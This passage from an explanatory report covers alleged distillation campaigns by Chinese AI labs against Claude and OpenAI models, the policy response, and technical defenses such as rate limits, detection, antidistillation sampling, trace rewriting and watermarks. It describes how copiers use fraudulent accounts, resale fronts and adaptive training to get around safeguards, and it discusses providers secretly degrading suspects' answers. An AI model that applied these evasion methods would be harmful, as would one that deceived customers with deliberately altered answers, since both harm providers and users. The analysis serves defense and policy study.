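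An exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Moonshot, like DeepSeek, sent customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot kept "at least a portion". Attributing exchanges to a company also takes some judgment, because some accounts in Alibaba's pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well.

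The evidence about MiniMax is more circumstantial. In February Anthropic reported that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. By September Anthropic had concluded that MiniMax was running a resale service through a shell company, which offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to harvest customers' exchanges with those models. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from outside vendors, and a contract claim is weakest in that situation.

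OpenAI's September 2026 report described the campaign, discussed earlier, to extract hidden reasoning traces. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, adds that the number of suspicious users rose to 15,000 before OpenAI stopped the activity on July 28. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot, but it published no technical evidence, citing security, and said it wasn't clear whether all the activity was connected. Anthropic's account of Moonshot using a similar technique against Claude makes the attribution more believable. But the technique alone doesn't identify the operator, since outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August.

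The NSA, CISA and FBI also accuse Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. One of the models listed for Moonshot is GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a license that lets anyone build on it, so distilling it by training on its outputs isn't unauthorized.

### How much the copying mattered

If each of the 150,000 exchanges with Claude in Anthropic's first report on DeepSeek contained between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, the total would be between 0.3 and 1.5 billion tokens. That would equal between 0.002% and 0.01% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

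That comparison understates the data's importance, because a developer would use such examples for fine-tuning, which takes far less text than pretraining, the initial training that produces a base model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that R1's fine-tuning set held 6.4 billion tokens, according to CNAS. The same 0.3 to 1.5 billion tokens would make up 5% to 23% of a set that size. In experiments described earlier, training on only 10,000 examples with reasoning traces produced sizable gains. Grading requests can matter more than their length suggests, because a single score can determine whether training reinforces an answer thousands of tokens long.

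CNAS also cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that this total, even divided among the three accused companies, exceeds R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. At the average length implied by Lambert's estimate, its exchanges would contain about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set.

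Sokhansanj similarly argues against alarm. DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet built some of China's best models, which suggests that distillation wasn't decisive. Sokhansanj also cites Lambert's view that distillation helps train smaller models, often open ones, and asks whether it helps much with models near the frontier. The argument from DeepSeek's low count was reasonable in July 2026, but the September figures have weakened it. On the same assumptions, 12.1 million exchanges would contain 24 to 121 billion tokens, or roughly 4 to 19 times R1's fine-tuning set.

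NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, which they infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. But scale and sophistication are evidence of effort, and a company can put a lot of effort into something that helps only a little. CNAS argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for these companies to distill on this scale if it weren't helping much. The strength of that argument depends on how much the distillation cost. At $15 per million output tokens, the list price of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models in 2025, 1.5 billion tokens cost $22,500, which a large lab would readily spend on a minor improvement. The argument has more force for Alibaba, whose 151 million exchanges would have cost roughly $5 million to $23 million at that price.

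The agencies complain that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Adding the $22,500 would raise it by 0.4%. The published figure is a poor measure of V3's full cost, mainly because it excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek itself stated.

Some evidence comes from inside China. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. If losing access to teacher models delayed the release, those models were presumably contributing something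 important. But this explanation comes from one anonymous source, and a delay in a model of about 3 trillion parameters could have many causes.

A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS concedes that no outsider has the necessary models and data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It also concedes that two explanations fit the strength of Chinese models in science and programming equally well. Those skills may be easier to distill, or Chinese developers may have given them priority. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes a material benefit quite plausible, but it doesn't establish that distillation is the core of any company's progress.

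### Replies and the charge of hypocrisy

The accused companies have mostly said little in public. Alibaba hadn't responded when the Chinese state-run Global Times covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson calling an earlier White House accusation "groundless". Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's AI industry research institute, told the newspaper that distillation is common across the industry and that Chinese companies had progressed by lawful means. He accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" to keep others from catching up.

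Tian is right that distillation is common, and American companies do it to each other. Sokhansanj reports that Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". But the fact that distillation is common doesn't refute the allegations about false accounts or secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude.

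Musk also made the best-known charge of hypocrisy, saying that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors over its use of pirated books. The leading US labs also trained their models on huge amounts of other people's work without permission.

Just Security answers that the cases aren't equivalent, because the Chinese labs used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions. Authors can also sue a US lab in a US court and, as the settlement showed, recover a lot of money. Above all, it argues that the government's interest in keeping advanced capabilities from China's military doesn't depend on whether American labs behaved well.

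The points about remedies and national security are persuasive, but the distinction based on fraudulent access is less clear than it looks. The authors also complained about how Anthropic had acquired the books, which it took from pirate websites. In both disputes, the wrongful acquisition is easier to condemn than the training. A lab that defends learning from public text without permission will find it hard to argue that nobody may learn from its model's text, but it can still object to fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Sokhansanj similarly favors action against fraudulent access but opposes any new property right in model outputs, which would let leading labs learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from them.

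### The US government's response

In a memorandum issued on April 23, 2026 (NSTM-4), the White House accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. It promised to help US companies defend themselves and to hold the offenders accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a White House official accused Moonshot in July of distilling US models to build Kimi K3.

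The US government has been slower to impose penalties. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it, and a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration had delayed adding them to avoid friction with Beijing. As of October, the government had put no Chinese open-model company on the list over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but for its role in China's military modernization.

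A listing might not stop distillation, because the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat answering API requests as an export. CNAS warns that US providers might still be free to serve a listed company. CNAS and Just Security therefore want an executive order under emergency economic powers, which could bar US companies from providing such services and eventually freeze the labs' assets. Just Security proposes escalating the penalties in stages, with clear conditions for lifting them, partly because China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

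## How well the defenses work

Legal penalties come slowly, if at all, so providers rely mainly on technical defenses. Some limit how much text a copier can collect, and some detect copying as it happens. Others make the text less useful for training, or help prove afterward that someone trained on it. All of them make the service somewhat worse for ordinary customers. A defense that stops a student on a small budget may do little against a company with money and patience.

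### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens an account can use in a given period. It is the obvious remedy for what OWASP calls unbounded consumption, and it works well against someone with a single account.

Per-account usage limits work badly against someone with thousands of accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came from about 24,000 accounts, or about 667 exchanges each, which a busy developer could reach in a day. In the campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September, about 4,000 users made 16,000 requests in two days, or about four each. Some accounts may have been used much more than average, but no workable limit would block a typical account in either campaign.

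Collecting N exchanges under a limit of q per account takes N/q accounts. If Anthropic had allowed each account only 100 exchanges in total, the same campaigns would have needed 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000. But a limit that low would make the product useless to most paying customers. Copiers can also get accounts in bulk, and Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Rate limits therefore raise a copier's costs only to the extent that accounts are hard to get. They also do little against small projects. Zhang and colleagues' experiments used 10,000 queries, which would take 15 accounts at the campaigns' average of 667 exchanges per account.

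### Detecting a campaign

Single requests rarely look suspicious. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of honest customers might write that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Anthropic's detection systems look for this kind of repetition, for heavy use concentrated on a few skills that are valuable for training, and for links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronized patterns. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

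Copiers are rare among a provider's customers, which makes even a good detector unreliable when it judges accounts one at a time. Take a hypothetical provider with 10 million accounts, 10,000 of them malicious. Its detector catches 95% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones:

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Innocent | 9,990,000 | 99,900 |
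| Total | 10,000,000 | 109,400 |

Under 9% of the flagged accounts are malicious. If the provider banned them all, it would lose more than ten honest customers for every copier it removed. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% for even half of the flagged accounts to be malicious.

Judging accounts in groups helps a great deal. Suppose the same 10 million accounts form linked groups of ten, each entirely malicious or entirely innocent, and the provider flags a group only when the detector flags at least three of its accounts. If the detector's errors are independent, an innocent group has about a 1 in 8,800 chance of being flagged. The provider would flag about 114 innocent groups and practically all of the 1,000 malicious ones, so nearly 90% of flagged groups would be malicious.

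In practice, a detector's errors aren't independent. Ten employees who use the same internal tool may send similar prompts from one network and pay with one card, so a detector that misjudges one of them will probably misjudge the rest. Resellers are another problem. The network that Anthropic described mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests, so some people who lose their accounts in a group ban may have had nothing to do with the copying, although they were using an unauthorized service.

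OpenAI bans whole groups of coordinated accounts. The total is between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the rate rose sharply over the summer, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 on OpenAI's November announcement. OpenAI says it aims to leave copiers with less data and make them pay more and wait longer for it. That is more realistic than preventing copying, but the number of bans doesn't show whether OpenAI is succeeding. Anthropic reports that new accounts quickly replace the ones it bans, so a high count could mean that detection is working or that replacement accounts are cheap.

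Detection also takes time. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but the campaign had reached over 13 million exchanges by the time of Anthropic's report. OpenAI took about three weeks to stop the July campaign, long enough to collect a useful fine-tuning set if the requests succeed.

Identity checks make it harder for copiers to get accounts. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes it says copiers exploited most. The extra paperwork delays honest students and small companies, who are the least able to handle it. The checks also can't catch a copier who gets the text from someone else's customers, as MiniMax allegedly did through its resale service.

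Sharing information between companies helps against copiers who split their requests among several providers so that none of them sees the whole campaign. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities, and says that partners who had seen the same actors confirmed some of its attributions. The three agencies also want services that resell access to many models to take part. Sharing puts customers at risk, however, because one company's mistake could lock someone out of every major model.

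Public evidence on whether these defenses work is mixed. Anthropic described its classifiers in February, yet it later counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. Better detection might explain part of that increase, because a provider can count only the exchanges it detects. Evidence in the defenses' favor includes a thinly sourced report that better American safeguards helped delay Z.AI's new model.

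### Antidistillation sampling

A provider that can't keep a copier from collecting text can try to make the text bad training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a way to do this while the model is writing. The provider doesn't know which student the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the *proxy*. For each possible next token x, it estimates how much learning that token would harm the proxy:

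Δ(x) = ⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇ log p(x | earlier tokens; θ)⟩

Here θ stands for the proxy's weights and ℓ for its loss on the task that the provider wants to protect. Each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises a quantity fastest. The inner product is positive when making token x more likely also raises the loss, in other words when learning x makes the proxy worse at the task. The provider then picks the next token with probability proportional to

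exp( log p_T(x) / τ + λΔ(x) )

where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature (which controls how random the choice is) and λ sets the strength of the defense. Suppose that τ is 1 and the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.7 for the second, their probabilities become about 0.43 and 0.57. The teacher now prefers a token that it finds plausible but that is harmful to learn from.

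Savani and colleagues compare two copies of the proxy, one adjusted to do slightly worse at the task and the other slightly better, and favor the tokens that the worse copy gives a higher probability than the better copy does. This avoids calculating a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, which would be far too slow.

*Antidistillation Sampling* tested its defense with a 7-billion-weight teacher distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and a 3-billion-weight Llama student. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the defense lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. Raising the temperature until the teacher lost the same amount didn't hurt the student. Stronger settings of the defense hurt both models more. In a talk of the same name, published by the research organization FAR.AI, co-author Zico Kolter described a setting at which the teacher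 scored about 80% and the student fell from 62% to about 45%. The teacher's text was mostly reasonable but had strange insertions, such as computer networking codes in a problem about middle school students' money. Kolter expected that people could get around the defense.

### Students that adapt

Two groups have since shown how. The original test assumed a passive copier, who asks each question once and trains equally on every reply. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, let the copier give more weight to the replies that help the student most. They also tested a cheaper defense of their own, a "product of experts", which steers the teacher away from text that it finds much more likely than a proxy student does. These are their GSM8K results:

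| Defense | Teacher accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

With antidistillation sampling, the teacher loses about five points and a passive student loses 23, but an adaptive student loses only about as much as the teacher. The copier in this experiment didn't send extra queries or rewrite the text, so a more resourceful one could presumably recover more.

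The defense also takes more computing time than it first appeared to. Savani and colleagues estimated that their method doubles the computation, while Allouah and colleagues measured 2.9 times the generation time on GSM8K and 3.9 times on a harder set of math problems. A provider that applied the defense to everyone would have to pass the cost of the extra computing on to its customers.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, reached a similar conclusion by varying what the copier can do. Cleaning up the collected text was enough to restore much of the student's lost accuracy. When the copier sent twice as many queries as it had questions, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the three weakest of the defense's five settings. At the stronger settings, the defense makes so many answers wrong that an honest customer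 would often have to ask again. If the copier asks again only as often as that customer would, the student also recovers almost completely. An optional API feature weakened the defense further, though Anthropic has removed that feature from its recent models.

Altered text may also reveal the defense to a copier, who can then filter the text or change how it collects more. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) object that antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical text, and that DOGe, a defense that retrains the teacher's last layer, produces reasoning that users can hardly follow. Hartman and colleagues argue for changing fewer tokens. If a provider adds random noise of variance σ² to the scores for k tokens, the expected divergence from the teacher's normal output is at most kσ²/2, so changing fewer tokens lowers the bound. Their own method, TraceGuard,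 targets the few sentences in which a model plans its next step or expresses doubt about its last one. Those sentences also show a person checking the reasoning where it changed course, so TraceGuard may take away something users need even if it is hard to notice.

Defenses like DOGe, which alter a model's output, have little text to change when the copier wants only short verdicts. *JudgeStealer* (2026) found that a DOGe-style defense barely affected a student model copying another model's ability to grade answers.

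### Rewriting the reasoning

The most impressive results come from a simpler idea, which is to rewrite the teacher's reasoning after it is finished. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model do the rewriting, keeping the answer correct but making the text worse to learn from. A third model proposed instructions for the rewriter, and the team kept those that most impaired a set of test students.

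On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 74.9% after training on the original text and 13.6% after training on the rewritten text, a drop of 61.3 points. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student's score dropped 49.1 points. The teacher's accuracy rose by 2.9 points on GSM8K and by 22.3 points on the harder math set.

That last result probably won't carry over to a leading lab. The teacher had 7 billion weights and the rewriter about 120 billion, and Ma and colleagues explain that the rewriter was correcting the teacher's mistakes. A lab protecting its best model has no stronger model to correct its mistakes, and a weaker rewriter might introduce new ones. Customers would also have to wait for a second model to rewrite every reply. Allouah and colleagues found that this kind of rewriting can make the reasoning considerably harder to check.

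The effect on students survived some attempts to undo it. Ma and colleagues tried paraphrasing the rewritten text with a small program and, separately, giving more weight to the most informative steps. Both made the student even worse. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tested a related defense, which corrupts the style of the reasoning, against a stronger paraphraser that works on whole paragraphs, and the student still did badly. But a well-funded copier could have a capable language model rewrite every example. The copier could also discard the teacher's reasoning and reconstruct new reasoning from the answers, as Zhang and colleagues did, or repair the student with reinforcement learning, which Javaheri and colleagues found defeats many such defenses.

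These experiments also differ from the services that need protection, because they mostly protect visible reasoning on math problems, with a small open model as the teacher. OpenAI and Anthropic already show summaries instead of full reasoning, so they would have to apply the defense to summaries, answers and records of an agent's work. A similar defense is already in use. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code showing that Anthropic inserted fake tool descriptions into some sessions of its coding assistant, apparently to contaminate any training data that a copier collected.

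### Altering a suspect's answers

The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". Altering only suspects' answers would spare most customers the loss in quality, but it makes the detector's mistakes more harmful. In the hypothetical above, 99,900 innocent accounts would get worse answers. These customers may not know to appeal, as they would if they lost their accounts, and may use the answers in software or a financial report without suspecting anything. At the setting in Allouah and colleagues' table, they would get about five more wrong answers per hundred math problems.

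The benefit of serving degraded text depends on the copier not noticing. But by the agencies' own account, these companies run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures" and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. They will probably notice degraded text and discard it. This still wastes some of their money, but blocking their accounts would do much the same without deceiving anyone.

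The advice is easier to defend if the provider acts only on groups of accounts it has strong evidence against, and does not alter final answers. If the provider misidentifies a customer, making the reasoning harder to learn from wrongs that customer much less than giving them a false answer.

### Watermarks

An output watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text. In the best-known method, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary at random before each token. A fraction γ of the tokens become favored, and the model makes those slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the favored tokens. If s of the T tokens in a text are favored, the test statistic is

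z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of favored tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the favored-token count under chance. With 1,000 tokens, γ = 0.5 and 560 favored tokens, z is 60 / 15.8, or about 3.8. Unmarked text would score that high only about once in 13,000 tries. With 100 tokens and the same 56% share, z is only 1.2, which happens by chance about one time in nine.

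A watermark shows that the teacher wrote a text. Showing that a student *trained* on the text is harder, because the provider has to find the pattern in new text that the student wrote. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) found that fine-tuning passes on a faint trace. With access to the student's weights, the researchers could detect it with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Several of the accused Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so a provider could realistically have this access.

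Detecting a faint trace requires a lot of text. If a student picked favored tokens 51% of the time instead of 50%, reaching a z-score of 3.8 would take about 36,000 tokens. This may be why the method did poorly in Ma and colleagues' experiments, which used at most 50 test questions. With 20 questions, it never identified either of two Llama students, although it identified a Qwen student in 88% of trials. It also reduced the teacher's accuracy from 89% to 71%.

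False alarms are worse than misses when a positive result leads to an accusation. Ma and colleagues also tested an older method that marks text by swapping synonyms. With five questions, it identified the 8-billion-weight Llama student in 94% of trials, but it had a false alarm rate of 76% on a model that hadn't trained on marked text.

Their own watermark is a secret association between a trigger phrase and a particular reply, instead of a statistical pattern. The rewriter adds it to 10% of the reasoning traces, and a student that has learned it gives that reply when prompted with the trigger. A test of 20 questions identified all three students in at least 99% of trials, with false alarms in 2% of trials for one model and none for the others. The watermark survived filtering, paraphrasing and a 2025 technique designed to remove statistical watermarks, all of which made the students much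 worse at math.

These false-alarm rates come from repeated trials on only three models. They measure how much the result varies with the choice of questions, but not how often other innocent models would respond to the trigger. A 2% rate would also be too high for screening, since testing 1,000 innocent models would produce about 20 false accusations. The students learned from only one teacher, while the accused companies allegedly used many, which would weaken the mark.

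Even a perfect watermark would show only that marked text was in the training data, not who collected it or whether they broke any terms. The text could have come from ordinary web pages, which is how DeepSeek says OpenAI answers got into V3's training data. A provider would still need account records to show deliberate copying, though a watermark could supply evidence of training, which those records lack.
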